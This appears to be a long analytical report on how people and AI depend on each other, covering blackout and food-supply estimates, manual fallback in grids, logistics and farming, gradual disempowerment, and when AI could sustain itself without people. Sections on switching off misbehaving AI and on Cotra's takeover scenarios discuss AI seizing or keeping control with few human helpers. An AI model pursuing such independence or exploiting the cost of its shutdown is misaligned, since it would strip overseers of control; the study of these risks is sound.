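Africa's result may be too optimistic. The model overestimates yields where they are already very low, and much of the missing data is for Africa. In the model, rice also grows better without pesticides, an odd result that the researchers suspect comes from poor data.

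Real losses would probably be larger everywhere, because the model leaves out seed supplies and farmers' skills. Most corn farmers plant hybrid seed, which gives high yields for only one year, and there may not be enough traditional seed to replace it. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, was that yields would fall by 60%.

None of these figures is an estimate of deaths. The world harvests roughly three billion tonnes of cereals a year, and a person living on grain alone needs about 260 kilograms. A harvest 35–48% smaller would be enough for 6 to 7.5 billion people, and one 60% smaller would be enough for about 4.6 billion. Other crops would add to this, but the calculation doesn't subtract grain for seed, spoilage or animal feed, and it assumes that grain reaches everyone who is hungry. The results are higher than the fertilizer estimate might suggest, mainly because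 so much grain now goes to livestock and fuel.

### Would a year without power kill 90% of Americans?

The best-known prediction about a long blackout is that it would kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. The number comes from the novel *One Second After*, in which an EMP attack shuts down the United States and 90% of its people die. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described an advance copy at the 2008 hearing. Asked if this was realistic, Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range."

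Graham admitted that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people. Graham reasoned that the country would go back to a mostly rural economy, which could probably support about 30 million, but cited no model of food supplies, disease or transport.

Later versions often leave out the novel. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* presents the exchange as a warning from Graham. According to Power Magazine, former CIA director James Woolsey gave Congress two estimates of the death toll, two-thirds of the population or 90%, and credited the commission's 2008 report. The commission's members weren't consistent either. One member, Lowell Wood, gave its estimate as tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more". A later commission report predicted a blackout of a year or longer and, according to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns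 ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*, millions of deaths.

Militarist Monitor calls the commission a cornerstone of right-wing advocacy on defense, which is a criticism of its politics, not of the number. There is also a technical dispute about how badly an EMP would damage the grid. In The Washington Times (2017), writers on the commission's side accused the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, of misinforming the public about the danger. Even if the institute is right, that wouldn't settle how many people would die in a year-long blackout.

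Graham's estimate of 30 million seems too low. The United States had about that many people in 1860. By 1900 it had 76 million and was exporting grain, with very little electricity and no synthetic nitrogen fertilizer.

American farmers grow more than 500 million tonnes of corn, wheat and soybeans in a typical year. If yields fell by 48%, about 260 million tonnes would remain, enough for a billion people at 260 kilograms each. Most of it would be in the Midwest, far from New York or Los Angeles. For 90% of Americans to die in a year, the country would have to fail almost completely to harvest and move that food, or lose huge numbers of people to dirty water, disease and violence.

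In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) built a simulation that links the grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce, and tested it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. They found that a cyberattack on the American grid could seriously disrupt food supplies, but that sharing food fairly might prevent famine. If recovery took a year, as it might after an electromagnetic pulse attack, widespread famine could follow.

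The two models aren't independent checks on each other, because Blouin's and Moersdorf's teams share members and both have ties to ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after disasters. They are still better evidence than a novel. A year-long national blackout could plausibly kill tens of millions of Americans, but nobody has shown that it would kill 90% of the population.

### What a body can do that a machine can't

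People who survived the first shock would have some advantages over any machine. A broken arm usually heals with a splint and rest, whereas a broken accelerator has to be replaced. People can also live on a variety of foods, such as rice, potatoes or fish from a few kilometres away, and keep warm by burning wood.

Most importantly, people can reproduce without industry. A village can provide the food and care a baby needs without imported goods. An AI model can copy itself in minutes, but each copy needs hardware to run on, and nobody has made an AI accelerator without a worldwide supply chain.

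Human reproduction is slow, however. A child born on the day the factories stopped would take about twenty years to grow up and learn an adult's work. By then, at 9% attrition a year, more than four-fifths of today's accelerators would have failed. The time a population needs to recover is:

years to recover = ln(target population ÷ starting population) ÷ yearly growth rate

If a deadly disease left about 800,000 survivors, as in Vermeer's example, humanity would take about 920 years to get back to eight billion at 1% growth a year. Before industry, populations usually grew more slowly than that, partly because roughly half of all children died before adulthood.

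The human body can't heal every illness on its own. A person with type 1 diabetes needs insulin, and someone with kidney failure may need dialysis. Without antibiotics, more people would die of infections.

Old farming skills are also rare in the countries that would need them most. Few farmers there have ploughed with an ox, and most cattle have never pulled anything. Moersdorf and colleagues assume one working animal for every five hectares. The world had 1.44 billion cattle in 2014, so there would be enough cattle but too few trained animals, harnesses and people who know how to use them. Farmers on small farms that still work this way could teach others, if enough of them could reach the places that need them before planting time.

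### If electricity never came back

If every generator, battery and solar panel in the world permanently stopped working, all AI systems would stop within moments. Their weights might survive on drives and tapes, but nobody could read them.

People would be alive but in trouble. Taps would run dry within days, and city residents would have to walk to reach water and then food. Most modern tractors and trucks need electricity to start or run, so the first year would be worse than the first year in Moersdorf's model. People would transport grain with sailing ships, animals, and any steam engines or old diesels they could get running.

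*Non-food needs if industry is disabled*, a summary from ALLFED, argues that if industry were lost worldwide, nearly everyone could still have water, heating and basic transport in the short and medium term, and that ships refitted with sails could take people to where the food is. This shows that enough materials exist, but organizing billions of people without phones or radio would be much harder, especially if nobody had made a plan on paper beforehand.

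History and the yield estimates suggest a rough range of 1.6 to 4.6 billion people who could live this way in the long run, which is 3.6 to 6.6 billion fewer than today. The lower figure is the world population in 1900, when farmers had hardly any electricity and no synthetic nitrogen. Survivors could probably support more people than that once they had enough animals and tools, because they would have better crop varieties and would know about germs. The upper figure is generous and comes from the 60% fall in yields. The population could drop below 1.6 billion first if transport and public order failed early.

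People could rebuild some industry without electricity. They once made steel, printed books and ran railways with coal and steam. But they could not make or run AI accelerators, because the machines in a chip factory and the chips themselves need electricity.

After a catastrophe, some solar panels and small dams would still work, and their owners would have to choose what to power. The 11 kilowatts needed to run Kimi K3 could instead supply nearly 50,000 people with 20 litres of water each per day from a 50-metre well, even if the pump wasted half the energy.

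## Human reliance on AI in grids, logistics and farming

If every AI system stopped tomorrow but the electricity stayed on, people would lose far less than in a blackout. Power plants would keep running, trucks would deliver food, and farmers could plant. In 2026, people still make most of the important decisions in these industries, and older software does most of the automated work. But companies have sometimes struggled after losing this older software, and AI could leave more companies vulnerable to the same problem.

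### Using AI, relying on it and being unable to go back

A farmer who asks a chatbot when to spray uses AI but doesn't rely on it, because without the chatbot the farmer could check the weather forecast and decide. A grocery warehouse that uses AI forecasts to order stock relies on AI if food would spoil or run out without them. The warehouse can't go back to ordering without AI if its staff could no longer do the work well enough, or soon enough, to prevent serious harm.

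The test of reliance on AI is manual fallback, people's ability to keep a service running by hand when its software fails. Fallback requires people, skills, tools and time, and is impossible without all four. For example, a hand-operated switch is useless if everyone who knew when to turn it has retired. Fallback can also be partial, as when staff with paper lists ship half the usual orders.

Organizations that lose AI can sometimes return to older software rather than paper. Power companies forecast demand with ordinary statistics for decades, and could do so again if they kept the programs. Losing AI should therefore usually be easier to cope with than losing all software.

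### What AI does in each industry

| Sector | AI in regular use | Pilots, early use and announcements | Older automation | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | Forecasting demand, ranking repairs, helping with inspections | Searching alarms, advising operators in real time | Tripping breakers, setting power plants' output, remote switching | How to reroute power, whom to cut off, when to restart a line |
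| Logistics | Forecasting sales, directing some warehouse robots | Driverless trucks on a few routes | Barcode scanning, route planning, automatic reordering | Which suppliers to use, what to do when a delivery fails |
| Farming | Finding weeds for sprayers | Driverless tractors for a few jobs, planning by chatbot | GPS steering, control of seed and fertilizer rates | What to plant, when to plant it, how to fix a breakdown |

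Utilities mostly use AI for planning. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that AI helps them forecast demand and choose which equipment to maintain first. Results that nobody can audit limit wider use. One expert said most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Staff who can't reconstruct this would also find it hard to take over from the system partway through a job.

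Control rooms have adopted AI more slowly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, says machine learning can give operators recommendations at critical moments, but the operators still make the decisions. In December 2025, NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from a US energy laboratory, noted that grid security rules did not allow cloud services. The laboratory is therefore developing AI that runs on site. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, shows one such tool, which helps operators interpret alarms. Such a tool could keep working even if every large data center shut down.

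Other grid tools are at an earlier stage. EPRI's *Real Time Operations* lists a prototype that uses a language model to search alarm records. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US Energy Department is funding tools to support operators in real time. This funding doesn't show that operators already rely on the tools.

In logistics, Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, along with an AI model it expected to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. If the model failed, Amazon could presumably go back to the older software and accept slower robots. Replacing the robots with people would be much harder, because some warehouses have robot-only floors with no aisles for people.

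Farming has a clear example of AI with a good fallback. John Deere's See & Spray machines use cameras and trained models to find weeds and spray only those. If the cameras fail, the farmer can spray the whole field, which uses more herbicide but still protects the crop.

### The cyberattack on UNFI

United Natural Foods is one of the largest grocery distributors in North America and the main supplier of Whole Foods. It handles about 250,000 products through 53 distribution centers and warehouses, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Cyberattack Disrupts Operations at United Natural Foods* (2025). On 5 June 2025 it discovered intruders in its network. It shut down its IT systems and limited shipments, Claims Journal (2025) reported, and some stores ran out of bread and ice cream.

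UNFI still had its food, trucks and workers but had lost the software that coordinated them. Staff processed orders by hand and looked for short-term solutions with customers. MIT CTL (2025), a logistics research center, says the fulfilment systems were down for almost 10 days. UNFI later reported that it was shipping regularly across its network again, after what Grocery Dive calls a multi-week outage.

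UNFI estimated that it lost $350–400 million in sales, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025). It also expected $65–75 million in costs before tax, including $20 million for extra labor, spoiled food and inefficient manual work.

The lost sales give a rough measure of how well the fallback worked. UNFI sells about $31 billion of goods a year, or $85 million a day, so it lost four to five days' worth. If it had sold nothing for 10 days and never caught up, it would have lost about $850 million, so more than half of those sales were either processed by hand or made later.

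Catching up can take much longer than the outage. Suppose a warehouse normally ships 100 truckloads a day but can manage only 60 by hand. After a 10-day outage, it is 400 truckloads behind. If it can then ship 110 a day, clearing the backlog takes another 40 days, and much of the fresh food will have spoiled by then.

Shoppers who found empty shelves could try another store. A fault in an AI system shared by many distributors would be more dangerous, because the stores they supply could all run short at once. There is no sign that the industry is close to this, but several food retailers have already been disrupted in the same year. Fortune (2025) reports that a separate cyberattack stopped the British chain Marks & Spencer from taking online orders for more than six weeks, and that an attack on Co-op, another British grocer, left some of its shelves empty.

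### The solar storm of May 2024

Corn farmers lost accurate GPS on 10 May 2024, when charged particles from the sun disturbed the upper atmosphere and distorted the signals. Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* reports errors of up to 70 metres in the central United States. An error of 70 metres spans more than 90 corn rows, which are usually about 76 centimetres apart. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, but signals stayed unreliable for up to two days.

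Farmers quickly came to depend on GPS. During the last major storm of this kind, in 2003, fewer than 10% of industrial farm machines relied on it, according to MPR News (2026). By 2024, about 70% of American farmers relied on GPS guidance, an agricultural economist told Farm Progress.

Many farmers didn't know what had gone wrong, and some thought their machines had a mechanical fault until they talked to friends. *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers* describes tractors lurching back and forth until their drivers took over or stopped. But a Minnesota farmer told MPR News that her John Deere had no switch for planting manually. Farmers who still had mechanical row markers, which scratch a line in the soil for the driver to follow, weren't affected.

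Even farmers who could steer by hand had a reason to wait. One chain of John Deere dealers warned, in messages obtained by 404 Media, that planting while the signal was inaccurate would cause problems at harvest. Machines used later in the season follow the same digital lines, so if a row is planted crooked in May, they can crush or miss plants months later.

Waiting was expensive because rain had already delayed planting. By 12 May, farmers had planted 49% of the corn crop, compared with 60% a year earlier. *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn*, a research summary from Kansas State University, reports a first conservative estimate of $500 million in losses. That is less than 1% of the value of that year's American corn crop, which was worth more than $60 billion.

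The loss per farm was also fairly small. farmdoc daily's *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* cites a calculation, based on conditions in 2011, that losing half a day of fieldwork in late April cost a farm $2,684 if the farmer planted the missed land at the end of the season. A GPS failure lasting the whole planting season would be much worse, though farmers would have time to find old row markers or practise steering straight by hand. AI might help too, since a tractor with cameras could follow the last row without a satellite.

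### Switching by hand in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies within half an hour and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) explains that the attackers locked the operators out, then opened the circuit breakers through the operators' own control screens.

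The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, flooded a call center with fake calls, and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. The 2016 analysis counts at least 27 disconnected substations but notes that the real number was probably higher. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a US program on industrial cybersecurity, gives a figure of more than 50.

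The substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. According to E&E News, crews drove out, found the open breakers and restored power by hand within six hours. Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, give much of the credit to operators who still knew how to run the grid manually. But the companies went without their automation for almost a year, so they needed enough people to keep running it by hand long after power was restored.

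A simple formula shows why this may not work everywhere:

hours to restore power = substations to visit × hours for each visit ÷ crews

If each visit takes an hour including the drive, nine crews can restart 50 substations in under six hours but would need more than four and a half days to restart 1,000. A US official similarly told E&E News in 2016 that manual control is easier for a company in one small region than for one spread across several states.

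Attackers have also become faster. Lee and Conway say the 2015 attack took 20 people about 45 minutes. In 2016 the same attackers built software that could do the equivalent in 45 seconds, but crews still had to drive to each substation, which was no faster than before.

### How people lose the ability to go back

Companies often lose their manual fallback as a side effect of saving money. A company that automates a job needs fewer people to do it, and those who remain get less practice. Later it may buy machines without manual controls, because nobody has used the old controls in years. Software can also let a warehouse hold two days of stock instead of five, which leaves staff three fewer days to get a manual system working if the software fails.

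Some grid jobs are too fast for people, such as tripping a breaker within about a tenth of a second of a short circuit. A relay does this, and its fallback has to be a simpler machine instead of a person. Other jobs may become too complicated for people. A white paper summarized by the American Public Power Association says control-room work demands more and more attention and abstract reasoning, which leads many companies to consider AI. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* adds that today's operators often have less institutional experience to draw on than earlier ones did. OATI sells grid software, so it has an interest in presenting AI as the solution.

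The best measurements of skill loss come from other professions. Doctors at four Polish endoscopy centers found precancerous growths in 28% of ordinary colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22% of those they did without AI afterward. This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized trial, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop.

NASA researchers tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. Most could still fly well by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble recognizing failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. Grid workers might likewise remember how to throw a switch for longer than they remember how to work out which one to throw. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of grid operators, warehouse planners or farmers.

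### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could eventually lose its influence over the future through this kind of reliance, even if no AI system tried to seize power. In their view, economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because both need people's work. Workers can strike, for example, and a state that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably satisfied. If AI did the work instead, people would lose much of this influence.

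Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives the process. A company that insists on close human supervision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster and more cheaply. People also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". If young people avoid training as grid operators because they expect the job to vanish, utilities will run short of operators and need AI sooner.

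In the worst case, the economy stops maintaining the infrastructure that people need to survive, because serving AI systems pays better. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger, in which many small disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

The argument depends on AI improving enough to replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The speed of recent progress in AI makes that assumption look more reasonable for office work than for repairing power lines, where robots are still far behind.

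A stronger objection is that failures can prompt people to restore their fallback before it is gone. UNFI's losses gave every distributor a reason to practise working by hand, and the attack in Ukraine made American utilities reconsider manual controls. But a company counts only its own losses, so even a sensible distributor may spend less on fallback than the public would want. UNFI's estimate, for example, doesn't include the time shoppers spent looking for food elsewhere.

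People can rely on a machine and still control it. Billions of people depend on electricity, but they haven't lost control of the grid, because people still run it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI is different because it can replace those people. Their mechanism is plausible, and the incentive to cut staff is already visible. It is much less certain that this process would end in disempowerment, and the evidence from grids, warehouses and farms doesn't settle the question.

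### When switching AI off hurts people too

People can stop an AI system by cutting its power, but a threat to do so is credible only if they would accept the consequences. Switching off a misbehaving system might mean a few days of overtime if staff are well prepared to do its work manually, but food deliveries could stop if they aren't. The people responsible might then hesitate or wait for more proof, even though cutting the power would still work.

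A company may shut down systems it depends on even when doing so is expensive. UNFI relied on its systems to supply thousands of stores, but it switched them off to contain the attack. Its lost sales averaged $35–40 million for each of the 10 days. But UNFI knew that intruders were in its network, and it could still ship some food by hand. A company that only suspected its AI of misbehaving, and had no other way to fill orders, would find that decision harder.

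Replacing one AI system with another would often be easier than going back to manual work. A distributor that doesn't trust one company's model could switch to a competitor's if its other software works with both. Switching wouldn't help if all the available models had the same fault, or if people had to shut down the data centers that ran them.

### What it costs to keep the old switches

American utilities are trying to preserve some of their manual controls. In *The ‘MacGyver Project’*, Kauffman describes an industry plan for running the grid without its digital systems. The plan includes keeping the "pistol grip" handles that workers use to open and close substation circuits by hand.

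In September 2026, New York began requiring utilities to report their use of AI twice a year, including what kind of model they use (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). Regulators were worried about a "growing dependency" (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). The reports should show where utilities use AI, but they won't train anyone to work without it.

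When a 2016 bill in Congress proposed spending $11.5 million to study non-digital backups for the grid, the security specialist Cris Thomas called a return to manual operation "a step backward". He wanted companies to write safer software and fix its flaws faster. But better security doesn't help when software fails for reasons other than an attack, such as a solar storm or a bad update.

The cost of keeping people ready to take over depends on how quickly they need to do it. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 4.2 full-time workers. Staffing 100 important substations this way would take 420 workers and cost $42 million a year at $100,000 each. Giving 1,000 existing field workers two days of practice a year would cost about $800,000 in wages at the same rate, or about one-fiftieth as much, but they would still have to drive to the substations before they could take over.

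## When AI could sustain itself without people

No AI system can yet run a power grid without people, though a utility with hand-operated switches and trained crews can run its grid without AI. Forecasts of when an AI system could do so range from the early 2030s to never. Forecasters disagree mostly about robots and unwritten know-how, because AI is catching up with people much faster at office work.

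### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a vague term for AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would start with only the chips, power plants, factories and robots that existed that day.

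| Task | What the machines would have to do | When a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Stay powered | Run power plants, deliver fuel, keep coolant flowing | Within minutes to days |
| Repair | Fix pumps, power lines and the robots themselves | Within weeks or months |
| Replace | Make new accelerators, transformers and turbines | Over years, as the old ones wear out |
| Multiply | Dig more quartz, build more chip factories and data centers | As soon as the last finished chips are in use |

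AI systems could at first multiply without new hardware by making their software more efficient, so that more copies run on the same chips. Cotra expects those gains to run out. Over the following centuries, the systems would have to find new materials and energy sources as old ones ran low, and protect themselves from dangers such as solar storms.

An AI model could be as good as people at every task and still be unable to sustain itself without them. If people still built and maintained power plants, there might be too few robots to take over when those people died. Cotra expects AI to be able to sustain itself no more than a couple of years after it matches people, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work.

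AI could also run an economy by directing human workers. Lee imagines a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces through which it tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. If the workers stopped, the AI would soon stop running too.

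An AI also does not need to be self-sufficient to hold power. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical jobs, much as a king can rule without being able to farm.

### Fewer people, with less training

AI becomes self-sufficient when it no longer needs any people. Earlier milestones depend on how many people AI still needs and how skilled they have to be. An AI population that needs a million people, including chip engineers with decades of experience, is much more dependent than one that needs a thousand people who can follow spoken instructions.

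Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She considers a fall to thousands or hundreds especially important, because a takeover might then need only a small group of people who helped AI willingly or under coercion. For scale, slightly fewer than five thousand people worked on the Abilene data center at its peak.

In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra measures the same progress by how output would change if the people or the AI were removed. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all without people. Farming is nowhere near this. Tractors have multiplied what a farmer can grow, but if all the farmers stopped work, the tractors would sit idle and output would fall to zero. An industry reaches "parity" when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing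 the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner now only slows a chess program down.

An industry can't reach parity without adequacy. As long as it can't run without people, removing them would stop all its output, and removing the AI couldn't reduce output by more than that. When the whole chain that makes and runs AI systems reaches adequacy, AI will be at least close to self-sufficient, though it might be producing very little.

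### Counting the people AI needs today

Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain, list what people and machines do at each step, and track how the number of people changes. Nobody seems to have published a full count. Staffing figures from data centers and power plants, along with the sizes of two companies, provide a rough start.

| Layer | A rough number | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 30,000 people, at one per megawatt for 30 gigawatts of AI chips | Builders and visiting contractors |
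| Power plants | About 1,000, if 30 large gas plants supplied all the power | Line crews, gas fields, pipelines |
| Chip factories | TSMC has more than 80,000 employees | Makers of memory chips |
| Lithography machines | ASML has more than 40,000 employees | Thousands of parts suppliers |
| Raw materials | No good figure | Mines, refineries, chemical plants, ships |
| Support for all these workers | No good figure | Farmers, builders, doctors, teachers |

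The rows with numbers add up to about 150,000 people, or 1.5% of Cotra's guess of ten million. If that guess is right, nearly all the people AI needs work in the layers where workers are hardest to count.

Anyone counting the workers AI depends on would have to decide how to count those at shared suppliers. TSMC also makes chips for phones, and copper mines supply many industries. Assigning AI a tenth of the miners because it uses a tenth of the copper would be misleading, since a mine may need most of its crew to produce any copper at all.

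The last row has a different problem. Chip engineers need food, so today's AI indirectly needs farmers. But when a robot replaces an engineer, AI no longer needs the people who fed and housed that engineer. The total could therefore fall by more than the number of jobs robots take over directly.

### The last 1% of the work

Lee doubts that the number of people AI needs could fall to thousands. He argues that robots may do 99% of a job, but someone has to be there for the rest, and the work is spread around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something AI needs, a person has to be at that mine. People also climb telephone poles and pull cables through crawl spaces.

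Suppose, for illustration, that ten million people keep AI running at 100,000 sites, with 100 people at each. If machines took over 99% of the work, one job would remain at each site, or 100,000 in all. At 99.9%, only 10,000 jobs' worth of work would remain. But if faults needed fixing immediately, every site would still need someone there around the clock, which would take 420,000 people.

The number of people needed falls much further if the sites can run unattended for longer. If each site needed only one visit a month and one person could visit one site a day, about 3,300 people could look after all 100,000. AI could also give up most of the sites and rely on fewer mines and factories, but they would support a smaller AI population.

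Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This is a good argument that a few tasks that still need people wouldn't prevent fast growth. But AI still wouldn't be self-sufficient, because even an economy 20 times larger would stop if the people doing those tasks died.

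Going from 99% to 100% can also take a long time. Lee points out that ten years ago, the driverless taxi company Waymo had software that handled about 99% of situations correctly, and that nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

### Hands and breakdowns

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful but disagree about why. Cotra mainly blames the software that controls them. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements, whereas it is hard to build a robot that can pick something up without crushing it.

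Cotra has the stronger argument about robot hands. Workers have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robotic arms, so a machine much cruder than a hand can do skilled work if something intelligent controls it. Binder adds that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026). However, the robots in Meta's data centers still can't handle dense cabling.

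Robots' poor hands may also matter less if people redesign the work. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs, perhaps after people fit the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Lee's argument about durability is stronger. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years, and a cut finger heals. He contrasts the body with an imagined robot prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days.

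Real robots are already much cheaper than that. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

That calculation assumes the robot keeps working. It would do about $5,000 worth of work in a week, so a robot that broke down every week would make money only if each repair was quick and cost much less than that. In a self-sufficient AI population, robots would also have to do the repairs. If a robot ran for 160 hours between breakdowns and another robot needed 16 hours to fix it, about a tenth of the robots' working hours would go to repairs. If each repair took 200 hours, robots would break down faster than other robots could fix them.

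Manufacturers have published little about how long their humanoid robots run between repairs. AgiBot, the largest of them, told Global Times that mass production and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" from building a working prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. Three of the estimates below come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The others come from Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

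| Who counted | What they counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | Worldwide | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | Worldwide | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | Worldwide | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Chinese makers only | Over 30,000 |
| A Chinese industry committee | China only | Over 40,000 |

The trackers may disagree about what counts as a humanoid, since some models have wheels instead of legs. Every tracker that gives a trend reports very fast growth. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 from July to September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025.

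This is evidence against Lee's forecast by his own standard. He said in the debate that a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong.

But most of these robots don't do the kind of work AI would need. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and education, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Another 19% guided visitors or worked in shops. About 4,000 went to manufacturing (13%) and logistics (5%). DIGITIMES reports that growth in the third quarter came mainly from shops, theme parks and public venues.

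Robots are doing some real factory work. In March the Chinese company Galbot said a two-armed robot on wheels had passed acceptance checks on a production line at the battery maker CATL. UBTech, whose customers are mostly car and electronics manufacturers, raised its 2026 shipment target for one series of humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

Lee expects simpler machines to remain the better buy for most tasks. A robotic arm bolted to the floor can do 90% of a job if a person sets a box of parts beside it. Factories still buy far more arms than humanoids. They bought about 570,000 arms in 2025, though Denain and Rivière find that arm production takes about eight years to double. If automation continues this way, it will make people more productive, but factories will still need them.

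### From 10,000 robots a year to ten million

Cotra asked Lee whether, once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough, a steady doubling in production would be a fair guide to the future. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth and falling costs are predictable once they begin, but said that repair costs are a separate problem. The arithmetic of doubling is:

robots made per year = 10,000 × 2<sup>t/d</sup>

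Here t is the time since production was 10,000 a year, and d is how long production takes to double.

| Doublings | Robots per year | Time if d is 6 months | Time if d is 1 year | Time if d is 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Start | Start | Start |
| 3 | 80,000 | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| 6 | 640,000 | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| 8 | 2.6 million | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
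| 10 | 10.2 million | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Production in 2026 is about 54,000 robots a year, between the second and third doublings. Denain and Rivière estimate a doubling time of six months from 2022 to 2025, but they consider that trend unreliable because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing.

Between the fifth and sixth doublings, manufacturers would have enough cameras, batteries and wiring but would run short of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, so the world's whole supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers are easier to make than chips and don't need a clean room, so Denain and Rivière expect planned factories to supply enough for 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by 2030.

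Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 times the factory space of Tesla's Texas plant. By one estimate, 40,000 people would build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 would run them. That doesn't include the people who make the parts, so the first large generation of robots would depend heavily on human labor.

The number of robots in use also depends on how long they last:

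robots in use = robots made per year × working life in years

If factories made ten million robots a year and each lasted five years, the number in use would level off at 50 million. If each lasted only a week and nobody could repair them, about 190,000 would be in use at a time. Lee talks of needing 100 million to a billion robots and Cotra of millions, so whether the same factories were enough could depend on how long the robots lasted.

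### What the people in a chip factory know

Robots would also need to know what to do. Lee guesses that the chip industry could take decades to restart if all its workers vanished, because their tacit knowledge would be lost. This knowledge consists of thousands of details that workers carry in their heads, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular defect.

TSMC's factory in Arizona is the closest real-world test. TSMC began building it in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it pushed the start back to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Production began in late 2024 after all. In October 2024 a TSMC executive said the share of usable chips in early production was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan.

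The Arizona factory shows that a company can transfer chipmaking know-how overseas in under four years. But TSMC could fly in people who already had it, and its suppliers could send engineers when a machine malfunctioned. In Lee's example there is nobody left to ask, so the Arizona factory is better evidence of how fast people can teach this knowledge than of how fast anyone could rediscover it alone.

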